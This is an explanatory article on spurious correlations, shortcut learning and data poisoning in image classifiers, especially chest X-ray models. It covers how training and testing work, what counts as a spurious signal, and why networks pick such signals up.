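# Data poisoning and spurious training signals in image classifiers

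## How an image classifier learns from examples and how it is tested

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "horse" and "cat", or "collapsed lung" and "no collapsed lung". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the categories from examples instead of written descriptions. Developers give the network many pictures that people have already labelled, and training adjusts it to use whatever in those pictures helps predict the labels. That usually includes the object itself, but it can also include a photographer's watermark, a strip of printed text, a tube on a chest X-ray, or a pixel pattern too faint for a person to see. Researchers call such a signal spurious if it predicts the label in the training pictures but not reliably in use. Careless data collection introduces some spurious signals, and attackers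 plant others deliberately, which is called data poisoning. In both cases the classifier can score well in the laboratory and then fail on a whole class of pictures, which in a hospital can mean misclassifying patients' scans.

### Training as a search for weights

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers called pixel values. A neural network is a very long formula that turns those numbers into a probability for each category. The formula contains adjustable numbers called weights, often many millions of them. Before training, the weights are more or less arbitrary, so the probabilities are too.

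Training requires a measure of how wrong an output is, called the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, about 0.7 when it is 0.5, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01, so confident mistakes produce by far the largest losses.

The standard training procedure is empirical risk minimisation. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define it by a formula that amounts to this:

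$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th training image, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, $\ell$ the loss and $n$ the number of training images. The goal is to find the weights that give the smallest average loss over all the training images. The risk is called "empirical" because the average covers only the training images, whereas developers care about the images the classifier will be used on later. Nobody can try every setting of millions of weights, so the training program adjusts them in small steps. It takes a batch of images, calculates for each weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times.

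The formula contains images, labels and a penalty for wrong answers, but no term for which part of the image the network should use. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that has to sort waterbirds from landbirds and receives pictures and labels, but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird. A network can end up using a surprising part of the image. *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, a news article from MIT's computer science department, describes a classifier that reached over 90 percent confidence mainly from image borders that did not include the object.

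If every horse in the training set is brown and every cat is black, a classifier could learn that an animal with hooves and a long face is a horse, or that a brown patch is a horse. Both rules label every training image correctly and can bring the average loss close to zero, so the loss gives no reason to prefer the first. The difference appears only on images where the rules disagree, such as a picture of a black horse.

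Leask, Armstrong and Gorman built a real case of this kind from an old and probably invented story about a military tank detector. They collected pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, then used them to adapt a pretrained model, which is a model already trained on a large general collection that others can reuse for new tasks. The adapted model perfectly separated the thirty training pictures that they display. Nobody could tell from that score alone whether it had learned to detect tanks or bright weather.

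### The held-out test set

A good score on the training images is weak evidence that a network has learned a general rule, because a large network can memorise the images. Developers therefore set some of the labelled images aside before training and measure performance on those. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) describes this split into training and test data as the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. A network that has only memorised its training images will do badly on the test images. The test becomes less reliable if many teams compete on the same test set for years because, as Hardt also notes, their models may end up exploiting its quirks.

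A more basic weakness is that the test images usually come from the same pool as the training images. Developers usually split the pool at random, so both sets have the same statistical make-up (technically, they are "independent and identically distributed"). If all the horses in the pool are brown, all the horses in the test set are brown too, and a classifier that uses only colour scores perfectly. Testing it on ten times as many images from the same pool would not reveal the problem.

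Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, showed this with simple drawings of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could solve the task: the shape of the object, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or the position. A small network with three fully connected layers did very well on new drawings with the same arrangement, but no score on those drawings could have shown which of the three rules it used. When the researchers broke the link between position and category, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position. They add that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut, so the design of the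 network matters as well as the data.

Medical statisticians make a related distinction. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) use "internal validation" for a test on data from the same population as the training data, and "external validation" for a test on patients from a different place, period or setting where doctors might use the model. An external test can expose a shortcut that an internal one misses, but not if images from the new hospital carry the same misleading signal as those from the original one.

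Even a good score on held-out data does not determine how a model will behave in use. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) repeatedly trained models for tasks that included computer vision and medical imaging. They varied only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, a number that sets the starting weights, among other things. The models did equally well on held-out data from the training pool but differed on tests of behaviour that matters in practice. The researchers call a training procedure "underspecified" if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently in use.

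They propose adding tests that target particular behaviours. For the horse classifier, a developer could score black horses separately from brown ones (a stratified test), collect a new test set from another country where coat colours differ (a shifted test), or recolour a single photograph and check whether the answer changes (a contrastive test). All three require somebody to suspect that the classifier relies on colour, or at least to have gathered pictures in which colour does not predict species.

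### What the performance measures record

A slightly less tidy collection might include a few black horses and a few brown cats. A classifier that still uses only colour gives every brown animal a 0.95 probability of being a horse and every black animal a 0.10 probability. It answers "horse" if the probability is 0.5 or more. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Group in the test set | Images | Probability given to "horse" | Correct answers |
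|---|---|---|---|
| Brown horses | 38 | 0.95 | 38 |
| Black horses | 6 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Black cats | 54 | 0.10 | 54 |
| Brown cats | 2 | 0.95 | 0 |

Accuracy is the share of all images that the classifier gets right: 92 out of 100, or 92%.

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the classifier catches. With "horse" as the positive category, that is 38 out of 44, or 86%. In medicine the positive cases are the patients who have the disease, so a classifier with low sensitivity misses many of them. Sensitivity depends on the decision threshold, the probability above which the classifier labels a case positive, and 0.5 is often the wrong threshold. Van Calster and colleagues discuss a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, for which doctors often recommend a threshold of 10%. At that threshold, they accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for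 each one performed on a malignant tumour.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The table has 44 × 56 = 2,464 pairs of one horse and one cat. The horse has the higher score in 2,052 of them, and the scores are equal in another 400, which each count as half. The AUROC is 2,252 / 2,464, or about 0.91.

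Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. The colour classifier is perfectly calibrated on this test set, because 38 of the 40 brown animals and 6 of the 60 black animals are horses, which matches its predicted probabilities of 95% and 10%. Calibration is separate from AUROC. If a developer divided every probability by 100, the ranking would stay the same, and so would the AUROC, but the probabilities would be far too low to use for decisions.

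Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the subgroup where the classifier does worst. Here it is 0%, because the classifier gets every black horse and every brown cat wrong. None of the other four measures indicates this problem.

The good figures also depend on the mix of images. If the test set held 25 animals of each of the four kinds, accuracy and sensitivity would drop to 50% and AUROC to 0.5, and the predicted probability of 0.95 would correspond to a real frequency of one half. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for testing image analysis, favours AUROC as the default threshold-free measure partly because it does not depend on how common the positive category is. That is correct, but AUROC still depends on the mix of images within each category. Doubling the number of cats while keeping the same proportion of brown ones would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but changing the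 proportion of black horses would alter it.

Real classifiers show the same gap in a milder form. Sagawa and colleagues made a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds, mostly waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard network trained by empirical risk minimisation classified every training image correctly. On test images, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the task was to distinguish blond hair from dark, and blond men made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Average accuracy there was 94.8% and worst-group accuracy was 41.1%. Later work on spurious signals still uses worst-group accuracy and both datasets, including *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical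 Ambiguity Sets* (2025).

Worst-group accuracy, though, can be measured only if somebody defines the groups. Sagawa and colleagues knew that backgrounds would mislead the network because they had arranged the backgrounds themselves. A hospital with a new set of X-rays has no list of groups to check. Habit also influences what developers measure. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of the organisers of 138 image analysis competitions held between 2018 and 2022. In 24% of the competitions, the organisers gave common practice as the reason for their choice of measures.

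### Random and systematic error

The colour classifier makes eight mistakes in a hundred, and these errors are systematic, meaning that they recur for every image of a certain kind. It will also call the black horse in the next photograph a cat, and so will any other classifier that learned the same rule from the same pool. If the errors were random, they would have no link to any particular kind of image, and a second photograph of the same animal or a second independent classifier would often correct them.

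Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, put the idea into a formula for medical image classifiers. A failure is systematic if, among images with the same true label $y$, the error rate $e$ is much higher for those with some shared attribute than for those without it:

$$e(S_{y,\text{attr}}) \gg e(S_{y,\neg\text{attr}})$$

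$S$ is the set of images in question. For the label "horse" and the attribute "black coat", the left side is 100% and the right side is 0%.

The same distinction applies to mistakes in the data. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) draws it for measurements that software extracts from scientific papers, but the reasoning carries over to images. If several independent sources report the same quantity, a single mistake stands out because most of the other values are correct. A systematic error repeats and can outnumber the correct values. Statistics alone cannot then identify the error, so the paper uses physical knowledge or records of where each value came from. Similarly, in an image collection where nearly every horse is brown, the black horses look like exceptions.

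A test score measures how many answers were right but does not directly show what produced them. To investigate that, researchers often use an attribution map, or saliency map, a heatmap meant to show which pixels influenced a prediction. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used such maps in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* to argue that standard scores can be as high for a strategy that relies on an accident of the dataset as for a valid one.

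A misleading signal can get into the training images through an accident of that kind, when the collector took pictures of one category from a source that left a mark on them. An attacker who can alter or add training images can also introduce a signal of their choosing. In either case, the signal may consist of changes in pixel values too faint for a viewer to notice.

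## What makes a training signal spurious

A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert through the chest wall to let out air or fluid, often to treat a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and it shows up clearly on an X-ray. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) points out that popular collections of chest X-rays often contain images taken after treatment. In those collections, a visible drain therefore predicts the label "pneumothorax". A classifier that relies on drains can score well on these images, but it doesn't help a patient whose lung has just collapsed and who has no drain yet.

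A spurious signal predicts the label in the training images but does not do so reliably when the classifier is in use. A shortcut is a decision rule, learned by a classifier, that relies on such a signal. The signal is a property of the data, so it can be present even if a particular classifier never learns to use it. Shortcuts are also called Clever Hans strategies, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. Steinmann and colleagues recount that Hans was responding to the questioner's facial expressions and failed when he could not see the face.

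*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a unified formal definition of a spurious signal. The main candidates are statistical and causal definitions, which classify some important cases differently, including the chest drain.

### The statistical definition

Let $Y$ be the label, $V$ the signal (1 if a drain is visible, 0 if not) and $X$ the image. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, describe a family of image collections by the formula

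$$P_D(X, Y, V) = P(Y)\; P_D(V \mid Y)\; P(X \mid Y, V)$$

$P(Y)$ is how common the disease is, $P_D(V \mid Y)$ is how often a drain appears in patients with and without the disease, and $P(X \mid Y, V)$ describes what the X-ray looks like in each case. Only $P_D(V \mid Y)$ depends on the collection $D$. The signal is spurious if it predicts the label in training and $P_D(V \mid Y)$ changes when the classifier is used. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same formula. Both papers hold $P(Y)$ fixed, because a change in how common the disease is would change the predictions even without a spurious signal.

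Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built training sets in which 75% of the X-rays with a pneumothorax showed a drain, and arranged the X-rays without one the other way round. For 200 images split equally between the two labels, that gives:

| | Drain visible | No drain visible |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 75 (aligned) | 25 (misaligned) |
| No pneumothorax | 25 (misaligned) | 75 (aligned) |

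The signal points to the right label in aligned cases and to the wrong one in misaligned cases. Here a visible drain means a 75% chance of pneumothorax, so a classifier that only detects drains gets 150 of the 200 images right. It would get 100 right if drains were equally common in both rows, and only 50 if the proportions were reversed, which is worse than giving every image the same answer. Puli and colleagues prove more generally that a model that makes the best possible predictions on one collection can do worse on another than a model that ignores the image.

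A shortcut becomes visible in cases where it conflicts with the true label. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) made two versions of an X-ray test set. They stamped a symbol for the disease on all the positive images in the aligned version and on all the negative images in the misaligned version. A network that had learned the symbol scored an AUROC near 1 on the aligned version and near 0 on the misaligned one.

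*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026), a paper on choosing between optimisation programs, gives a stricter statistical definition. It divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part adds information about the label beyond what the core part provides, and in use it adds none. For the drain, the test is whether its presence still changes the odds of pneumothorax among patients whose lungs look equally suspicious.

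That definition is too narrow for some image problems. In a collection of brown horses and black cats, body shape already identifies the species, so colour adds no information. The definition therefore doesn't count colour as spurious, even though a classifier can easily learn to use it. The formula from Puli and colleagues covers this case. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) is also too narrow, because it defines a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the class. Steinmann and colleagues object that a spurious signal can match the label perfectly, and that the strength of the link should not determine whether a signal is spurious.

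### Where the causal definition disagrees

In statistics, a correlation is usually called spurious if it is not causal. *Causality matters in medical imaging* gives the standard test: A is a direct cause of B if forcing A to take different values changes the likelihood of B while everything else stays the same. Moving a cow to a beach before photographing it does not change what animal it is, so the background does not cause the label.

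Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this idea into a requirement on the classifier. Let $X(z)$ be the image as it would have looked if the irrelevant factor had taken the value $z$. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

An invariant classifier gives the same cow the same label on grass and on sand. Nobody can photograph one animal in both places at the same instant, so this cannot be checked directly. Veitch and colleagues derive statistical patterns that any invariant classifier must show, and test for those instead.

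Each definition counts some correlations as spurious that the other does not. Bell and Wang (2024) give the example of moonlight and tides in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. The phase of the moon causes both brighter nights and larger tides, but the brightness does not affect the tides, so the correlation is spurious in the causal sense. It is also stable, so a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do fairly well.

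The chest drain is the opposite case. Doctors insert the drain because the lung has collapsed, so the link is causal, but it disappears among untreated patients. *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (Bellamy, Hernán and Beam, 2022) describes a longer causal chain. COVID-19 affects which hospital admits a patient, and the hospital stamps its own watermark on the X-ray, so the disease is a cause of the watermark. The link is gone at a hospital with a different watermark. The paper calls a signal a shortcut feature if at least one path that links it to the disease in training is missing or different in use, whether or not a causal path exists between them. This definition handles the drain correctly, but it also makes a signal's status as a shortcut depend on where people will use the model.

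*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses restaurant reviews to show that a correlation in a single dataset is a poor guide to causal relevance. If most reviewers like pizza, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, although swapping it for "sushi" would not change the reviewer's opinion. Conversely, suppose positive reviews are split evenly between "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing", and negative ones between "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". Then neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" by itself predicts whether a review is positive, but changing either word reverses the meaning.

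Eisenstein also offers a partial reconciliation, arguing that when conditions change, usually only a few parts of a system change, and how often two things occur together is more likely to shift than what a word means. Non-causal links are therefore less likely to last. This is a reason to be suspicious of them, but it doesn't prove that they will fail, as the tides show.

Few researchers use the causal definition. Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers on the subject and found it in 12. Far more often, papers called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), is harmful (80) or is one that a person would not use (53). Some papers gave more than one reason.

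The training images alone do not determine which signals are spurious, whichever definition a developer prefers. Two developers might collect the same pictures of brown horses and black cats, one to train a species classifier and the other to train a coat-colour classifier. The learning algorithm would receive identical data from both, but any rule that classifies a black horse correctly for one developer would misclassify it for the other. Similarly, *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) proves that for any learning algorithm, there is a family of datasets such that one predictor is 90% accurate on all of them, but the algorithm, trained on one dataset, does no better than chance on another.

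### Label noise, confounders, suppressors and context

Label noise means that some training labels are wrong. A spurious signal can exist even when every label is correct, as could be the case for the X-rays in the table above. Correcting the labels would therefore not remove the drain as a spurious signal. The two problems overlap when labelling mistakes follow a pattern. If someone marked every film from one scanner as diseased, for example, the scanner would predict the label without predicting the disease.

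A confounder is a common cause of the signal and the label. Hospitals often use portable scanners for patients too ill to leave their beds, who are also more likely to have serious lung disease. The confounder is how ill the patient is, and the signal is the marker that a portable scanner leaves on the film. Many machine learning papers call the signal itself the confounder. For example, Müller and Berens (2026) use the word for the patient's sex in a chest X-ray classifier in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. Steinmann and colleagues recommend reserving the word for the common cause.

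Spurious signals can also arise without a confounder. Veitch and colleagues describe selection, in which the rule for including examples creates the correlation. If a collection includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films attract that many, then "horror" will predict a high rating. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds living near water, from those that sampling introduced, such as a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures. They put data poisoning in the sampling group, because an attacker creates the correlation by adding marked images to the training set.

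A suppressor is a feature that carries no information about the label by itself but helps to clean up another feature that does. Suppose that a pixel's brightness is $X_1 = Y + W$, where $Y$ is 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog, and $W$ is 1 if a watermark covers the pixel. Watermarks are equally common on both animals. A brightness of 1 could then mean a cat without a watermark or a dog with one. If another pixel shows only the watermark, $X_2 = W$, the classifier can subtract it and recover the label exactly:

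$$X_1 - X_2 = Y$$

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, stress that the best possible classifier has to use suppressors, which often improves performance. A classifier that responds to a watermark may therefore be using it as a suppressor rather than as a shortcut. In their experiments, popular attribution maps mostly failed to distinguish the two.

Legitimate context is hard to separate from a spurious signal, because people also use surroundings to recognise things. *Spawrious* (2023), which presents a set of test images for this problem, accepts that context is not always harmful. It counts reliance on context as harmful when the context alone is enough to trigger a prediction, with no object in the picture. By that standard, a ship classifier may give some weight to water but must not report a ship on an empty sea. The standard covers false alarms but not misses,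 although a classifier that overlooks a ship in dry dock, or a pneumothorax on an X-ray with no chest drain, has also relied too heavily on context.

### Signals that stop varying

For someone sorting holiday photographs, water is good evidence of a ship and will probably remain so. But every frame from a camera fixed on a harbour contains water, so water cannot distinguish frames with ships from frames without them. A classifier that relies on water will keep reporting ships when the harbour is empty.

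The marker on X-rays from portable scanners is a similar case. Across a whole hospital, it correlates with how ill patients are, but *Shortcuts causing bias in radiology artificial intelligence* (2023) lists it among the spurious features on intensive care X-rays. In a unit where every patient is X-rayed in bed, every film has the marker, so a classifier cannot use it to tell which patients have a disease.

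Hospital markers are the hardest case for the definitions. The Gradient's *Shortcuts* describes a pneumonia classifier that could identify the hospital from a metal token on the scan and then predict fairly well from that hospital's pneumonia rate. If the model will only ever be used at the hospitals that supplied its training images, and their disease rates stay the same, the token will remain predictive, so it is not a shortcut feature under Bellamy and colleagues' definition. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* restates that definition as any site-specific predictor associated with the outcome, which would make the token a shortcut feature regardless. The original definition is more exact, because a signal cannot fail at a hospital where nobody uses the model.

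Even a reliable token is of little value to a model that serves one hospital, because every patient there has the same token. It can supply the right average, say a 30% chance of pneumonia, but it can't help the model tell patients apart. A classifier that used only the token would be perfectly calibrated in that hospital but would have an AUROC of 0.5.

### Can a signal that still predicts be wrong?

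Someone could defend the drain detector with the following argument:

1. A classifier's job is to predict the label as accurately as possible on the images it will receive.
2. If a signal still predicts the label in those images, using it can make the predictions more accurate.
3. A rule that makes a classifier better at its job is not an error.
4. Relying on a signal that still predicts in use is therefore not an error.

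Calibration gives the argument some support. Suppose that, as in the table above, 75% of a hospital's X-ray patients with a drain have a pneumothorax, while 25% of those without a drain do. Kina and Petersen point out that a classifier calibrated within each group must give average probabilities of 75% and 25%, and that ordinary training tends towards this result. A classifier that gave both groups the same average would be miscalibrated in at least one of them. The objection that a radiologist would not diagnose from the drain is also weak. As Bell and Wang observe, developers often want systems that outperform people, and such systems may need to use different evidence.

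The usual objection to the first premise is that what counts as doing the job well depends on the purpose of the task. A hospital wants a pneumothorax detector mainly to find collapsed lungs that nobody has noticed. In the table, the drain rule catches the 75 pneumothoraces in patients who already have a drain and misses the 25 in patients who don't. It is therefore useless to the patients who need it, despite its overall accuracy of 75%.

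Steinmann and colleagues deliberately make their definition depend on the task. They call a correlation spurious if it involves a feature that is not relevant to solving the task as intended. If the task were to identify a bird's habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's own features would be spurious. Veitch and colleagues likewise let the analyst of each problem decide what counts as spurious.

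A defender of the statistical definition can accept most of this by changing "the images it will receive" to "the images on which the answer matters". A drain predicts nothing among untreated patients, so it now counts as a spurious signal under the statistical definition too. In this case, the dispute is mostly about which patients to count, and a developer can settle it by specifying them before training.

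That does not resolve every case. Bell and Wang discuss programs that detect abusive comments online. Some minority groups are frequent targets of abuse, so mentions of them are a stable predictor of it. But a program that relies on these mentions will also flag harmless comments in which people mention their own identity. This is objectionable because the mistakes fall on particular people, even if the signal raises average accuracy.

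The portable scanner raises a different problem, because its marker can still predict disease among untreated patients. A doctor who reads the classifier's output usually knows that the patient is too ill to leave the bed. If the classifier raises its probability because of the scanner, and the doctor raises it again because the patient is bedridden, the same fact counts twice. Kina and Petersen give a formula that removes a group's base rate from a prediction. With an even chance as the common reference point, it divides the predicted odds by the odds of disease in the group. In a group where 75% of patients have the disease, the odds are 3 to 1. A prediction of 75% then becomes 50%, meaning the image added no evidence beyond group membership, while a prediction of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75%. A doctor who already knows the patient's condition needs the adjusted figure, but an automatic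 system that decides whose X-ray a radiologist reads first, with no other information about the patients, may do better with the original one.

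## Why training picks up spurious signals

Suppose a hospital collects equal numbers of chest X-rays from patients with and without a disease. A small mark unrelated to the disease appears on 95% of the diseased X-rays and 5% of the healthy ones. Training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss, so it helps to know how much the best possible classifier for these X-rays would use the mark.

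### What Bayes' rule recommends

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the odds of disease, meaning the probability that a patient has it divided by the probability that the patient does not. If the mark and the anatomy are independent among patients with the same diagnosis, then

$$\text{final odds} = \text{initial odds} \times \frac{P(\text{anatomy} \mid \text{disease})}{P(\text{anatomy} \mid \text{no disease})} \times \frac{P(\text{mark} \mid \text{disease})}{P(\text{mark} \mid \text{no disease})}$$

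The initial odds are 1, because the two groups are the same size. A visible mark multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and a missing mark divides them by 19.

If a diseased patient's anatomy favours disease by 4 to 1, the probability of disease based on anatomy alone is 80%. If the film has no mark, the odds fall to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%, and a classifier with a 50% threshold misses the disease. If a healthy patient's anatomy favours health by 4 to 1 but the film has the mark, the odds of disease are 19 to 4, a probability of about 83%, and the classifier raises a false alarm.

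A weaker correlation between the mark and the disease does less damage. If the mark is on 75% of diseased films and 25% of healthy ones, it changes the odds of disease by a factor of only 3. A diseased patient whose film is unmarked then gets odds of 4/3, or a probability of about 57%, so the classifier still detects the disease, but with less confidence than the anatomy justifies.

The mark also lowers the loss, which is why training takes it up. Suppose the anatomy favours the right answer by 4 to 1 on 80% of films and the wrong answer by 4 to 1 on the rest. With the 95% mark, a calibrated classifier that uses only the anatomy has an average loss of 0.50. One that uses only the mark has a loss of 0.20, and one that combines them correctly has a loss of 0.16. Because 19 always outweighs 4, the combined classifier gives the same yes-or-no answers as a rule that checks only for the mark. Its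 accuracy therefore depends on where the test films come from:

| Test films | Mark only | Anatomy only |
|---|---|---|
| From the same pool as the training films | 95% | 80% |
| From a hospital where the mark and the disease are unrelated | 50% | 80% |
| From a hospital where the mark is on 5% of diseased and 95% of healthy films | 5% | 80% |

The combined classifier has not malfunctioned, since it makes the best possible predictions for the films in the training pool.

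### Signals that are easy to extract

Networks often rely on a signal more than Bayes' rule would justify given the training data. To measure this excess, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished two properties of a signal in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. Predictivity is how reliably the signal indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

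In one study, researchers generated artificial data with two signals. The core signal indicated the right label 90% of the time, and the shortcut signal was less reliable but stronger in the input. Because the researchers had generated the data themselves, they could calculate the best possible classifier and measure how much more a trained network relied on the shortcut than that classifier did. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as strong as the core signal, networks relied on it more than the best classifier did, and the excess was larger in deeper networks.

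The researchers found the same pattern in pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where each shape's colour indicated the label. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too much on the circle when it was larger than the square, even if the circle's colour was less predictive. In pictures from Waterbirds, the researchers kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and made the background gradually more predictive. Accuracy on images where bird and background disagreed fell much faster for the network than for the best possible classifier. The network's accuracy improved when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of the background or took out the background's colour.

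A background is easy for a network to pick up partly because it fills so much of the picture. Size alone would not explain why networks also learn watermarks and printed letters, which are usually small.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules even when more complex ones would work as well or better. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a signal's simplicity by how few straight pieces the boundary between the categories needs, so a signal that separates them with one straight cut is the simplest.

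Their best-known experiment used 50,000 training images, each with a handwritten digit on top and a small photograph below. One category paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. Four kinds of image network all reached 100% accuracy. Randomly shuffling the photographs between test images left the predictions essentially the same, but shuffling the digits reduced accuracy to chance. A network that had to tell the cars from the trucks without any digits reached 95.4%, so the photographs were learnable.

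The digits alone determined the label, so ignoring the photographs was not an error by the standard of Bayes' rule. A second experiment is better evidence that networks rely too heavily on simple signals. Each input was a list of numbers. A single cut on one of the numbers separated the categories correctly 95% of the time. Each of the other numbers determined the category every time, but the categories alternated along it in seven bands, so no single cut could separate them. Networks trained on these lists relied only on the simple number and reached about 95% accuracy, and an extensive search over training settings did not improve this. Once the researchers removed the simple number, the same networks learned the banded numbers and reached 100%. The data are artificial, however, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that real photographs produce equally extreme behaviour.

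### Which of several equally good cues a network uses

The digits and photographs had only two cues. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), Scimeca, Oh and colleagues compared four at once, using drawings of simple shapes in three categories. In training, each category had its own colour, size, shape and orientation, so any one cue was enough for a perfect score. The researchers then tested the network on every combination of the cues. A small blue triangle might have the size of category 1, the shape of category 2 and the colour of category 3, and the network's answer would show which cue it had used.

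All three kinds of network that the researchers tested relied far more on colour than on any other cue. Two of them used almost nothing else, and their accuracy on the other cues was 33.3%, which is chance for three categories. The third, a 20-layer ResNet, also made some use of size, then shape, then orientation. The order hardly changed over ten runs with different starting weights. When the researchers left colour out, the networks relied most on size. In photographs of faces, networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of these cues fully explained the networks' accuracy on the faces, so they probably also used a cue that nobody had labelled.

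Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by how complex a network each cue requires. They looked for the smallest ResNet that could learn each cue almost perfectly, with under 1% error on the training images:

| Cue | Weights needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

Earlier theory suggests that the chance of a network with random weights following a particular rule falls exponentially with the rule's complexity. Far more weight settings would therefore produce a colour rule than an orientation rule, so training would be more likely to end at a colour rule. The researchers tested this by taking networks that relied on shape, size or orientation, randomly changing their weights and retraining them. The larger the change, the more the retrained networks relied on colour.

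By the same reasoning, a stamp with the same brightness and outline on every film should be easier to learn than a collapsed lung, which looks different in each patient. This fits the results, although the drawings do not test it directly.

### Gradient starvation

Simplicity explains which signal a network is likely to learn first, but not why it often fails to learn the others later. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a mechanism called gradient starvation. The gradient is the set of numbers that the training program uses to adjust each weight. With the usual logarithmic loss, an image's contribution to the gradient is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Images that the network already classifies correctly and confidently therefore contribute almost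 nothing.

In the hospital example, an untrained network gives every film a probability of 0.5, so each diseased film contributes 0.5. Once the network has learned the mark, it gives the marked diseased films 0.95 and the unmarked ones 0.05. The average contribution is then

$$0.95 \times (1 - 0.95) + 0.05 \times (1 - 0.05) = 0.095$$

Once the network has learned to use the mark, the training pressure to learn anything else has fallen by four fifths, although the network has not yet learned any anatomy. If the mark were on every diseased film and no healthy one, that pressure would fall towards zero.

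Tachet des Combes and colleagues made brightness a perfect signal of the label by brightening pictures of dogs and darkening pictures of cats. A network trained on these pictures classified every altered test picture correctly, but only 43.2% of unaltered ones, worse than guessing. The training pictures still showed whiskers, ears and outlines, but the network had not learned to use them.

They also proved a limit for a simplified network. Suppose all images in a category contain one reliable feature and 10% also contain a second, equally reliable one. If training stops once the network classifies every image in the category with 99.99% confidence, it will classify an image containing only the second feature with at most 72% confidence.

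*Gradient Starvation* (2020) later generalised the theory. It proves that, in a simplified network with two linked features, strengthening the dominant feature weakens the network's final response to the other. It also proposes a remedy, spectral decoupling, which penalises very large outputs to keep the network from becoming extremely confident through one feature alone.

The main demonstration trained a network to separate coloured handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour matched the label 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 80% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test data. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy, and adding the penalty raised it to 68.4%. A network trained on grey digits reached 73.0%.

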